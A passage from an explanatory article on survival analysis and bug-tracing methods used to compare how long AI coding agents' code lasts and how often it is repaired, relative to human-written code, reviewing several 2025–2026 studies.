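Researchers often report the median lifetime, the age at which the curve falls to 50%. Here the curve never falls that low, so the median is unknown. An alternative is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of days that a change stays unmodified within a fixed period. It equals the area under the curve over that period. For the first 90 days, this is 5 × 1 + 15 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.8 + 30 × 2/3 = 70.5 days.

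### Hazard ratios and the Cox model

Most researchers compare agent code with human code using the hazard, the rate at which developers modify code that has survived unmodified so far. Suppose that, of the lines still untouched on day 30, developers modify 1% of the agent lines and 2% of the human lines the next day. The hazard ratio (HR) for that day is the agent rate divided by the human rate, or 0.5. An HR below 1 means that developers modify agent code more slowly than human code.

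The usual way to estimate the ratio is the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 for agent code and 0 for human code, h₀(t) is the hazard for human code at age t, and the HR is e^β. The model is popular partly because h₀(t) can have any shape, so researchers don't need to know in advance whether code is most at risk in its first week or its third year.

If the hazard ratio (HR) is the same at every age, the share of agent lines that survive equals the human share raised to the power of the HR. When 60% of human lines survive, an HR of 0.83 implies that about 65% of agent lines do (0.60^0.83). It doesn't mean that agent code lasts 17% longer.

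Projects also differ in how quickly they change. Gurov estimated that the hazard of removal was 12.5 times as high in a fast-changing project (90th percentile) as in a slow-changing one (10th percentile). If agents worked mostly in slow-changing projects, their code would last longer whatever its quality. Researchers can control for this by stratifying the model by repository, which gives each project its own h₀(t). The model then compares agent lines only with human lines from the same project, so a project with only one kind of code adds nothing.

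A single HR also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays the same as the code ages. If it doesn't, the reported HR is a kind of average. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) shows that the ratio can change even when the effect on each individual doesn't. In its hypothetical trial, half of the patients have a hidden risk factor that makes their death rate five times as high, and a treatment halves every patient's death rate throughout. The HR begins at 0.5. Because the treatment keeps more of the high-risk patients alive, by year 5 they make up 27% of the survivors in the treated group and 12% in the other group, and the HR has risen to about 0.7.

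The same thing can happen with code if some lines are much more fragile than others. A changing hazard ratio therefore doesn't prove that agent code becomes better or worse with age. Bartlett and colleagues also suggest comparing the share that survives to a chosen date, or the restricted mean survival time.

### How long ordinary lines last

Before agents were common, *Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) measured how long lines last in 89 actively developed projects with at least ten years of history. It counted a line as dead when somebody deleted it or changed anything other than its spacing. In the typical project, half of the lines were dead after 2.4 years. For the middle half of the projects, this took between 1.5 and 4.3 years.

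New lines were the most likely to change. Spinellis and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution to each project, which makes the hazard at age t proportional to t^(α − 1). The hazard falls with age when α is below 1, and α was below 1 or very close to it in all 89 projects, with a median of 0.52. At the median, a year-old line is only about 15% as likely to change on a given day as a week-old line.

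A different method gives a similar lifetime for Gurov's TypeScript projects. Half of the lines were gone within 3.0 years if a moved or rewritten line counted as the same line, and within 1.3 years if it counted as deleted.

Coding agents are too new for studies on this scale. Following code for three weeks covers less than 3% of the typical median lifetime, and a year covers less than half. The studies below therefore compare agents and people mostly during the period when any new code is most likely to change.

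### The first three weeks

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 110,000 PRs opened between June and August 2025 by people and five agents: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. To measure survival, they sampled 1,560 commits from merged PRs for each agent and 1,560 for people. They usually took a PR's first commit because it was most likely to be entirely the agent's work. For Copilot they took the second, since the first is often an empty placeholder.

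They then checked whether the lines each commit added were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Their main measure was the share of commits in which every added line survived. For people, this share was nearly half after three days. Every agent had a lower share than people at all three points. The differences were statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14.

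This measure penalizes large commits, because one edited line is enough for a commit to count as not surviving. If each line had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit (the median size of a human PR in the full dataset) would survive intact 55% of the time, and a 376-line commit (the Claude Code median) only 2% of the time. Developers tend to change neighbouring lines together, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still explain part of Claude Code's result. Size is a weaker explanation for Codex's result, because its PRs were about as large as human ones.

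Another doubt is that the three periods start at the commit rather than the merge, and the first commit in a PR usually comes before the review. If a reviewer asks for a correction and the agent makes it the next day, the agent's original lines may count as having failed, although the faulty version was never merged. Some of the difference between agents and people could therefore come from how much they revise a PR before the merge.

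The sample also covers projects of different popularity, but Popescu and colleagues don't report comparing agents and people within the same project. Their result is reasonable evidence that agents' first attempts change a little more often than people's, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the code that projects accept.

### Five months or more after the merge

Rahman and colleagues measured survival from the merge and compared code within projects. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 PRs in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. The PRs came from AIDev, which ends on 1 August 2025, so the researchers could observe every line for at least five months.

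A few enormous PRs complicate the comparison. One PR contributed 41.6% of all of Devin's lines. Suppose an agent has nine PRs of 100 lines each, and developers modify 30 lines in every one. It also has a tenth PR with 10,000 lines that nobody touches. Overall, developers have modified 2.5% of the agent's lines, but they have modified 27% of the lines in its average PR. In their main analysis, Rahman and colleagues gave every PR the same total weight, which corresponds to the 27%. They also repeated the analysis with every line weighted equally:

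| Group compared with human code | HR with PRs weighted equally (95% interval) | HR with lines weighted equally (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised agents | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

The supervised agents are Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers direct more closely than Devin. Developers modified these agents' lines at a 24% lower rate than human lines in the same project when PRs were weighted equally. Weighting lines equally barely changes that estimate, but its interval becomes much wider because the result depends on a few very large PRs. None of the differences is statistically significant under this weighting, but that doesn't show that agent and human lines last equally long.

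Copilot and Codex account for the supervised agents' result, with hazard ratios of 0.75 and 0.69. The estimates for Cursor (1.81) and Claude Code (1.66) are above 1, but the sample has so few of their PRs that both intervals run from below 1 to above 3.

The hazard ratio also changed as the code aged, which breaks the proportional-hazards assumption. For all agents combined, it was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Agent code therefore had no advantage in the period that Popescu and colleagues studied. On average, agent lines stayed unmodified only 0.8 days longer than human lines during the first 90 days and 2.2 days longer during the first 150, and neither difference was statistically significant.

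Timing may explain some of the later advantage. The median PR from supervised agents dates from 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for both people and Devin. A typical line from a supervised agent therefore reached day 100 later in the year than a typical human line, when the project may have been quieter. Rahman and colleagues checked this by limiting the analysis to PRs merged from 16 May onwards. The HR for supervised agents was still 0.73, but Devin's fell to 0.61, which suggests Devin's weaker result in the full sample partly reflects when people used it.

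A stricter check compared only code from the same repository and month. The hazard ratio for supervised agents rose to 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month had both agent and human PRs, so the estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out a real advantage.

Differences in the type of work seem to matter less. When Rahman and colleagues compared PRs of the same type within a project, such as bug fixes with bug fixes, the hazard ratio for supervised agents was almost unchanged at 0.77. The study is fairly good evidence that developers did not discard agent code sooner than human code. The evidence that agent code lasts longer is weaker and applies mainly to Copilot and Codex, although the estimates still favored supervised agents in most of the 88 analyses that Rahman and colleagues later ran on the same code.

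### What changed after the January 2026 version

The first version of *Will It Survive?*, which Rahman and Shihab released in January 2026, concluded more boldly that agent code survives significantly longer. Its HR of 0.842 was almost the same as the revised 0.83. The two versions differ much more in their methods and in how certain the estimate appeared.

| | January 2026 version | Revised version |
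|---|---|---|
| Sample | 210,184 lines in 201 repositories | 648,959 lines in 215 repositories |
| Comparison | Across all repositories, with adjustments for stars and number of contributors | Within each repository |
| Weighting | Every line counts equally | Every PR counts equally |
| HR for all agents (95% interval) | 0.842 (0.833 to 0.852) | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| Share of lines modified | 53.9% for agents, 69.3% for people | 28.0% for agents, 34.5% for people |

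The interval in the January version is about nine times narrower because the model treated each line as a separate piece of evidence. Lines from one PR tend to survive or be removed together. Gurov found that when developers later removed lines that had arrived in the same commit, two-thirds of those lines disappeared together in a single later commit. A thousand lines that one person deletes at once are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The revision therefore clustered its standard errors by PR to account for the correlation between lines from the same PR.

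The revision also left out third-party code that developers had copied into their projects and code generated by tools. Such code made up 34.1% of the human lines in the new sample but less than 4% of the lines from either group of agents. Updating a copied library can change thousands of lines at once, and those changes don't measure how durable the developer's own code is.

The results for individual agents changed the most. In the January version, Cursor and Claude Code seemed to write the most durable code, because developers modified only 38.7% of Cursor's lines and 41.0% of Claude Code's. In the revision, both had hazard ratios well above 1. Neither version included enough pull requests from either agent to support a conclusion, but the earlier result looked convincing because it was based on thousands of lines.

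### How survival can be higher while the hazard ratio is above 1

When Xia and Miller's study of 182 repositories ended, 75.8% of agent lines were still unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines. Yet the hazard ratio was 1.11, which means that developers modified agent lines slightly sooner, though the difference was not significant (95% CI 0.85 to 1.45).

Both can be true because the percentages combine all the projects, while the HR compares lines within each project. An invented example with two projects shows how this works:

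| Project | Human lines that survive | Agent lines that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Busy project | 400 of 800 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Quiet project | 180 of 200 (90%) | 704 of 800 (88%) |
| Both together | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 794 of 1,000 (79%) |

Agent lines survive less well in each project, with hazard ratios of about 1.15 and 1.21 if the ratio is constant over time. They survive much better overall because most of them are in the project where little code of any kind changes. A model that ignored which project each line came from would give a hazard ratio of roughly 0.4.

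An overall hazard ratio (HR) can mislead even without uneven groups. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, point out that it can fall outside the range of the subgroup HRs even in a randomised trial, where chance alone decides who is in which group. Researchers therefore can't assume that the HR for all projects combined is an average of the HRs within individual projects.

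Differences in line age and file type probably also contributed to the gap in Xia and Miller's raw figures. The HR accounts for the agent lines being younger because each line counts only while it is under observation, and Xia and Miller adjusted it for file type as well as project. They don't report the effect of each adjustment, so we can't tell which one did most to turn a ten-point advantage into an HR above 1.

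The interval is compatible with developers modifying agent lines at anywhere from a 15% lower rate to a 45% higher one, so the result doesn't show that authorship makes no difference. The interval also overlaps with Rahman and colleagues' interval, so a hazard ratio of about 0.9 would be consistent with both studies.

An average HR may not be very useful here. Xia and Miller estimated a separate HR for each of 177 projects, and these varied so much that they attributed essentially all of the variation to real differences between projects rather than to chance. They probably overstate this, because the separate estimates don't seem to account for lines that change together, which makes each project's HR look more precise than it is. Even so, a team deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from its own repository than from the overall HR of 1.11, provided it has enough merged PRs of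 both kinds.

### Does code that lasts longer work better?

Code can last because it works. Spinellis and colleagues suggest that old lines have proved themselves, since people have had years to find fault with them. But they also suggest that some lines acquire a "don't touch" status because developers are afraid to change anything that seems to work.

They found some signs of this caution. In 81 of the 89 projects, lines removed by their own author had a shorter median life than lines removed by someone else. More experienced developers also tended to remove older lines. Fear is only one possible explanation, since authors are often still working on code they have just written, and experienced developers may be responsible for older parts of a project.

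For agent code, the effect could go either way. If nobody on the team wrote or fully understands a function, it may last longer only because people avoid changing it. But a developer who is reluctant to edit the function can ask an agent to rewrite it. Rahman and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation for the supervised agents' advantage. A developer who starts a Copilot or Codex task and reviews the result may feel responsible for the code and check it more carefully. This is a guess, since they did not measure it.

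Code can also last because it is test code. Rahman and colleagues found that developers modified lines in test files at a 27% lower rate than other lines. Tests made up 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines and 24.1% of human lines, so some of the agents' advantage in survival could come from writing more tests. A long-lived test isn't necessarily a good one, because developers have no reason to edit a test that passes whatever the program does.

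Finally, code can last because nobody uses it. Repository history shows how often a file changes, but not how often its functions run. Rahman and colleagues adjusted for whether a line was in a test file and for the file's history, including its age and how often it had changed in the previous three months. The adjustment raised the hazard ratio for all agents from 0.83 to 0.88. They estimated that the kinds of files agents worked on explained about a quarter of the difference. Some of the rest may still be due to unused code, because a file that changes often can contain a function that nobody calls.

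A researcher could test this further by looking at what happened around each surviving line. Suppose two of the bookshop's discount lines have lasted 180 days. One is in a function that developers have edited 20 times since the merge, and the other is in a file that nobody has opened. The line in the busy function is better evidence of working code, because several people had a reason to read it and a chance to change it.

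Short survival is equally weak evidence that code was bad. In Gurov's data, 45% of the lines that did not survive disappeared when somebody deleted the whole file, and another 19% disappeared in commits that removed more than 100 lines from one file. These deletions usually reflect a decision about a feature or module. If the bookshop stopped offering discount codes, all the agent's remaining lines would disappear on the same day, including those that worked perfectly.

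Small edits are more informative about individual lines than large removals are. Gurov separated large removals from local revisions, in which a commit changed or deleted at most 20 lines of a file, and tried to predict both from what was known when each line was written. He measured the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order of risk, where guessing scores 0.5. Within a project, the models scored about 0.55 for large removals and 0.71 for local revisions. When Gurov counted every change as the same event, the score fell to about 0.56, because the large removals hid the pattern in the local revisions.

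This suggests that a survival study should treat the different ways a line can disappear as separate events. If the question is how often developers revise agent code, a line deleted with its whole file should count as censored on that day, since nobody can revise it any more. Gurov initially made a similar mistake in an earlier analysis of deletions, counting lines that developers had already rewritten as if they still existed, for an average of almost three years each. This made longer lines seem better protected from deletion as they aged, when in fact their advantage faded.

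## Is agent code repaired more often?

A survival study counts a bug fix and a redesign as the same event, so it can't show how often developers changed code because it was broken. To isolate defects, researchers usually either follow merged code forwards and classify the purpose of each commit that changes it, or start from a bug fix and trace it back to the commit that introduced the bug. So far the two methods have produced different results for agent code, partly because they miss different repairs.

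### Sorting later commits by purpose

The simplest classifiers search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug". Many projects make this easier by starting each message with a standard prefix, such as "fix:" for a repair or "feat:" for a new feature. Xia and Miller scored each possible purpose of a commit using these prefixes, other keywords and the types of file changed, then chose the highest-scoring one. If no purpose clearly scored highest, a language model chose one based on the message and file names.

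To check such a classifier, researchers compare its labels with a person's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of commits and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1. Xia and Miller report a κ of 0.94 on 100 randomly chosen commits that one of them had labelled.

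Rahman and colleagues ran a larger test on commits that had modified the lines in their survival study. They applied a set of keyword rules and three language models to all 5,303 commits, and compared the results with 618 labels assigned by hand:

| Classifier | Agreement with the human labels (κ) |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.70 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.71 |
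| Majority vote of the three models | 0.71 |
| A second person, on 100 of the commits | 0.68 |

The language models agreed with the first human labeler about as well as a second one did. They did equally well when they saw only the commit message, so their advantage over keyword rules didn't come from reading the code. Taking a majority vote of the three models added little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Their label matched the human one 86% of the time when all three agreed, but only 54% of the time when two did.

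Most of the keyword errors came from labelling too many commits as repairs. One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, but the keyword rules labelled it corrective because of the prefix. In 584 cases, the rules labelled a commit corrective while all three models gave it the same non-corrective label. In another 57, all three models labelled the commit corrective and the rules did not.

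Keyword rules can also misclassify commits because of an agent's signature. When Rahman and colleagues matched parts of words, the keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This raised the share of modifications classed as preventive to 29.7% for agent code and 18.8% for human code, and doubled the measured difference between the two groups. An error like this is easy to miss because it looks like a real difference between agents and people.

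Xia and Miller's high κ suggests that their rules work much better than the ones Rahman and colleagues tested. But a random sample of 100 commits probably contains only a handful that repaired agent code, too few to show whether the classifier makes different mistakes for agents and people.

### When a line can end in several ways

A developer might change a line to fix a bug, add a feature or tidy the code. Once someone replaces the line to add a feature, nobody can repair the original. Statisticians call these competing risks and commonly handle them in two ways.

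A cause-specific hazard is the rate at which bug fixes change the lines still in place. If somebody changes a line for another reason, the researcher treats it as censored from that day. A Fine-Gray model instead keeps that line in the denominator, even though a bug fix can no longer change it, so its hazard ratio reflects the share of all merged lines that bug fixes eventually change.

Suppose an agent and a person each merge 1,000 lines. In the first month nobody fixes any bugs, but other work replaces 100 of the agent's lines and 500 of the person's. The next day, bug fixes change 9 of the agent's remaining lines and 5 of the person's.

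| Method | Agent lines fixed that day | Human lines fixed that day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 1.0 |
| Fine-Gray | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 1.8 |

The cause-specific ratio is more useful for judging whether the code still in place has more defects, while the Fine-Gray ratio is more useful for predicting how many merged lines will end in a bug fix. In this example, the agent looks worse under Fine-Gray only because other work removed fewer of its lines.

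Comparing code within projects, Xia and Miller estimated a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 1.49 with a Cox model (95% interval 1.05 to 2.12) and 1.46 with a Fine-Gray model (1.02 to 2.08). The two estimates are almost the same, so the higher repair rate isn't a side effect of agent lines being changed less often for other reasons.

Bug fixes account for most of the difference. By day 180, they had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, consistent with their hazard ratio of 1.51. The estimates for security fixes (1.20) and reverts (1.42) were also above 1, but too imprecise to establish a difference. The difference in repairs appeared soon after the merge, and Xia and Miller found no clear change in the effect after the first 21 days.

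This is the most direct evidence that agent code needs more repairs, but it is not conclusive. The lower end of the main interval is only 1.05, so a modest change in the labels could make the result statistically insignificant.

The measure also counts lines rather than bugs, so a fix that rewrites 300 lines counts 300 times as much as a one-line fix. Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines. If agents rewrite more code than a person would to fix the same bug, agent code could have a higher repair rate without having more bugs.

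Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data and found that the direction of the result depended on the classifier. The corrective hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords, which would mean agent code needs fewer repairs, but 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant. Since the language models were more accurate, the repeat analysis gives weak support to Xia and Miller's finding, though it could not have confirmed it.

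### A share of changes is not a repair rate

Rahman and colleagues also asked what share of the commits that modified each group's code were repairs. They first corrected for classification errors, using the hand-labelled commits to estimate how often the classifier confused one purpose with another. With only two categories, corrective and other, the correction would be:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

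Suppose a classifier detects 80% of repairs and wrongly labels 10% of other commits as repairs. If it labels 24% of all commits as repairs, the true share is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%.

After the correction, the estimated share of repairs was almost the same for all three groups. By majority vote, repairs made up 24.0% of the commits that modified code from supervised agents, 24.4% for code from Devin and 23.6% for code from people. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the data don't show that developers modify agent code more often or less often to fix defects. The intervals extend several percentage points on each side, so a moderate difference remains possible.

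In the hand-labelled commits, however, repairs made up 28.1% of modifications to supervised agents' code and 21.1% of modifications to human code. That difference was no longer significant after correcting for the two comparisons with human code, and there was no such gap in the thousands of other commits, which language models classified. It may therefore be a quirk of the hand-labelled sample.

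Equal shares don't contradict Xia and Miller's hazard ratio, because two sets of code can have the same share of bug fixes among their later commits but different rates of repair. Suppose 10,000 lines of agent code later receive 40 commits, of which 10 are bug fixes, while 10,000 lines of human code receive 20 commits, of which 5 are bug fixes. Bug fixes make up 25% of the commits in both cases, but the agent code needs twice as many per line. Judging reliability requires the rate, because the share only describes what developers do when they return to the code.

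The same distinction affects how to read *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Bug fixes made up 11.73% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.76% of those to people's files. The lower share could simply mean that developers spent more time adding features to the agents' files, since new features made up 21.78% of the commits to those files, compared with 15.10% for people's.

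In this case, however, the number of fixes per file supports the same conclusion. The agents' files received 181 bug fixes, or 0.36 per file, and people's files received 284, or 0.56 per file. These counts don't adjust for the size or type of file, so they don't show that agents write fewer bugs per line. The classifier's precision was only about 78%. Caution or disuse could also explain the low count, as Sawada and colleagues acknowledge.

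### Checking follow-up fixes one by one

Counting repaired lines doesn't show whether the original change caused the problem, because a line can be correct when merged and need repair later because something around it changed. *Who Finishes the Job?* therefore checks each possible follow-up fix against the PR it might repair.

The researchers began by using four filters to find possible fixes for each PR. A possible fix had to merge in the same project within 30 days, have the task type "fix" in AIDev, and change at least one of the same files. The fourth filter excluded matches where the only shared files were ones that almost every PR edits, such as changelogs. In the period with data on both groups, 20.9% of agent PRs and 14.7% of human PRs had at least one possible fix.

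Two people then independently read 50 of the pairs, including the descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files, and judged whether the later PR was a direct fix. They agreed on 45 (κ = 0.77). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers later rechecked 60 pairs that the model had labeled direct fixes, 30 involving agent PRs and 30 involving human PRs, and confirmed 27 in each group.

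Most of the possible fixes were unrelated to any defect in the first PR. A verified fix followed 3.68% of agent PRs (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human PRs (95 of 4,063). Comparing PRs within the same project gave an odds ratio of 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities, 1.59. About half of the fixes in the 30-day period came in the first week.

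The study misses fixes that took longer than 30 days, changed only other files, or were part of a PR with another label. It applied the same rules to both groups, so these omissions may affect them equally. More seriously, it searched for fixes only among its own 6,774 agent PRs and 5,044 human PRs. The human PRs came from hundreds of popular projects over six months and can only be a fraction of those that people merged. In dotnet/runtime alone, the comparison group had 4,251 PRs in ten months.

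Missing human PRs would bias the result against agents, because people opened 89.1% of the verified fixes to human PRs but only 27.4% of those to agent PRs. If the data included only half of the fixes that people opened, adding the rest would raise the rate from 3.68% to about 4.7% for agent PRs and from 2.34% to about 4.4% for human PRs, and the difference would almost disappear. The actual coverage is unknown, so the odds ratio of 1.62 is weaker evidence than its interval suggests.

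### Tracing a fix back to its cause

The standard way to trace a fix back to the change that introduced the bug is the SZZ algorithm, which Kamei and colleagues used to label past changes. It is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who introduced it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains that the original version traces only the lines that a fix deleted.

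In the bookshop example, the developer's repair of the negative total might look like this, with a minus sign before each old line and a plus sign before each new one:

```diff
-# Subtract the discount
-total = basket - discount
-saving = discount
+# Subtract the discount, but never go below zero
+total = max(0, basket - discount)
+saving = min(discount, basket)
```

A researcher would apply SZZ as follows:

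1. Identify the commit as a bug fix, for example because its message includes the number of a bug report.
2. List the lines the fix removed or replaced. There are three.
3. Ignore the first line, which is a comment. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) explains that skipping comments, blank lines and formatting prevents harmless edits from looking like causes of bugs.
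4. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix to find who last changed the other two lines.
5. Record the resulting commit as the likely cause. Here it is the agent's first commit, which added the 75 lines for discount codes.

SZZ works in this case because the fix removed the faulty lines. If the developer had instead fixed the bug by inserting a new line that caps the discount at the value of the basket, the original algorithm would have had no removed line to trace. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) cites research on these missed causes, known as "ghost commits".

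The algorithm can also attribute a bug to the wrong person. Suppose a colleague had renamed `voucher` to `discount` in both lines the day before the fix. Running `git blame` would then attribute the lines to the colleague, although the agent wrote the faulty calculation. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that refactoring accounts for 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flags as introducing bugs, and that up to 15% of bug fixes include unrelated changes, which SZZ would also trace. Switching the method Git uses to compare files changes the result for 6% to 13% of bug-fix commits.

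Some newer versions of SZZ detect refactoring, and others use AI agents to search a project's history. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) still calls automatic tracing unreliable and says that agents reduce the problem without eliminating it. Comparing agents with people also requires knowing whether an agent wrote the commit, and a squash merge may have removed the agent's name from it.

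### The census that points the other way

Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified version of SZZ in their census and found no sign that agents introduce more bugs. For each bug fix by a person, they looked at the previous commit to the same file. They then compared how often an agent had made that commit with the agent's share of all commits in the project.

If Claude Code made 10% of a project's commits, and those commits were as likely as others to precede a bug fix, we would expect them to precede about 10% of the fixes. Claude Code's commits preceded fixes about a third as often as expected (a ratio of 0.33), compared with 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

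These ratios probably make agents look better than they are, because the method counts only fixes made by people. Suppose an agent makes 20% of a project's commits and introduces 20 of the project's 100 bugs, so its commits are as buggy as everyone else's. If the agent fixes half of its own bugs and people fix all the others, people make 90 fixes, and 10 of those (11%) repair the agent's code. Dividing that 11% by the agent's 20% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.56, the same as Aider's. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines.

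The files agents work on could lower the ratio further. If agents mostly create new files or edit documentation, their commits will rarely come just before a bug fix in the older code that people maintain.

Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files. The two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. However, line-by-line SZZ attributed that change to an agent in only 1.1% of the pairs, so attributing every change to a person would also have produced about 99% agreement.

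More fundamentally, the index lacks 15% to 46% of recent commits, so it often shows the wrong preceding commit. Khosravani and Mockus call this measure the weakest of their quality measures. It is much weaker evidence than Xia and Miller's hazard ratio, which is based on tracking the agent's own lines and includes repairs by both agents and people.

### Bugs that nobody has fixed

All of these measures miss bugs that nobody has found and fixed. Comparing code within one project helps, but the project's developers may not examine agent and human code equally closely. Suppose both have the same number of defects, and people find 60% of those in agent code but 40% of those in human code. If they fix everything they find, agent code will get 1.5 times as many repairs, close to Xia and Miller's result. This could happen if maintainers distrust agents and check their code more often. If agents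 mostly write features that few customers use, people would find a smaller share of the defects in agent code, and it would seem to have fewer defects than human code.

Scanning the code avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a bug. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep, a tool that searches for known insecure patterns, on the changed files before and after each commit. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per changed line of source code as people did, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe warnings. A second scanner checked for outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Agents introduced 1.10 times as many of these findings as people did per changed line in the files that list a project's packages.

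These differences don't depend on which code people choose to inspect, so extra scrutiny is less likely to explain the whole difference in repairs. But a warning may be a false alarm, and a scanner can't detect most errors in a program's logic. For instance, Semgrep probably wouldn't detect that the bookshop's total can fall below zero.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to agents

Security flaws are better documented publicly than ordinary bugs because maintainers and researchers publish advisories that often identify the fix. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these advisories to look for vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. It traces each fix back to earlier commits with `git blame` and checks those commits for signs of an AI tool. Language models then assess whether the suspected commit caused the vulnerability.

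Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the project scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It rated 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

The count is evidence that agent code has caused serious vulnerabilities, but not that it causes them more often than human code. Dividing 78 by 46,831 would give a misleadingly low rate, because only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace and many agents leave no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Georgia Tech researcher Hanqing Zhao calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound rather than a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories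 and seems to have relied heavily on AI. Most traces of AI are gone from its history, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases.

The monthly increase is also hard to interpret. Agents may have introduced more vulnerabilities because they wrote more code, but better searches for vulnerabilities or more frequent labelling of AI work would have raised the count too.

One entry in the tracker may be a dormant fault in long-lived code. It links Devin to a vulnerability in PDFME, a project for working with PDF files. The vulnerability lets a specially prepared file exhaust a computer's memory. PDFME also received the single PR that supplied over 40% of Devin's lines in the survival study by Rahman and colleagues. Developers had modified only 4.8% of that PR's lines by the end of 2025, but the sources don't show whether the vulnerability came from that PR.

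*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) also searches security advisories for signs of AI, but it examines the commits that fixed vulnerabilities rather than those that introduced them. To compare how often agents and people introduce vulnerabilities, researchers would need to trace both groups' flaws in the same projects, divide each total by the amount of code that group merged, and allow for the age of the code.

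## Does agent code add to a project's maintenance work?

Repair rates for individual lines and PRs don't show a project's total maintenance work, because that also depends on how much code its agents add. Suppose a team needs 5 follow-up fixes for every 100 PRs, and an agent helps it merge 200 PRs a month instead of 100. The team then has 10 fixes to make each month instead of 5, even though the code is no worse. A benchmark run covers one task at a time, so it can't measure this effect. Researchers have looked for it by following projects month by month, and by comparing projects that adopted agents with similar projects that didn't.

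### Months with more agent code

Xia and Miller studied whole projects as well as individual lines. At the end of each month, they calculated the share of a project's code that agents had written, then checked what share of the next month's commits were corrective. Their model gave each project its own baseline and accounted for the number of commits.

When the agent-written share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher (95% interval 5% to 12%). Among commits by people, the odds were about 9% higher (5% to 13%). If 20% of a project's commits are corrective (odds of 0.25), an 8% increase in the odds (to 0.27) raises that percentage to only 21.3%. If the same relationship held at all agent-written shares, the corrective share would rise from 20% to about 27% in a project that went from no agent code to 50%.

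Because of the one-month lag, the agent code was already there when developers made the fixes. The result therefore can't be explained by agents fixing many bugs in a month and thereby raising their own share of the code. But something else could have increased both agent use and later bug fixing. For example, a team preparing a major release might use agents heavily to finish its features, then spend the next month fixing bugs in everybody's code. Agents also became more common during the study, and Xia and Miller don't describe any adjustment for the calendar month. Anything else that increased bug fixing over the same year, such as better tools for finding bugs, could produce a similar result.

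Another weakness of the figure for human commits is that it rises when agents take over feature work, even if the number of fixes stays the same. Suppose a team makes 100 commits a month, of which 20 are fixes, and then hands 40 of its feature commits to an agent. People now make 60 commits, including the same 20 fixes, so their corrective share rises from 20% to 33%. The figure for all commits avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that agent code adds repair work.

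### Why the effect differs between projects

Xia and Miller estimated hazard ratios for 177 projects, counting every change and not only repairs. The ratios varied greatly, and the researchers tested whether six project characteristics could explain why.

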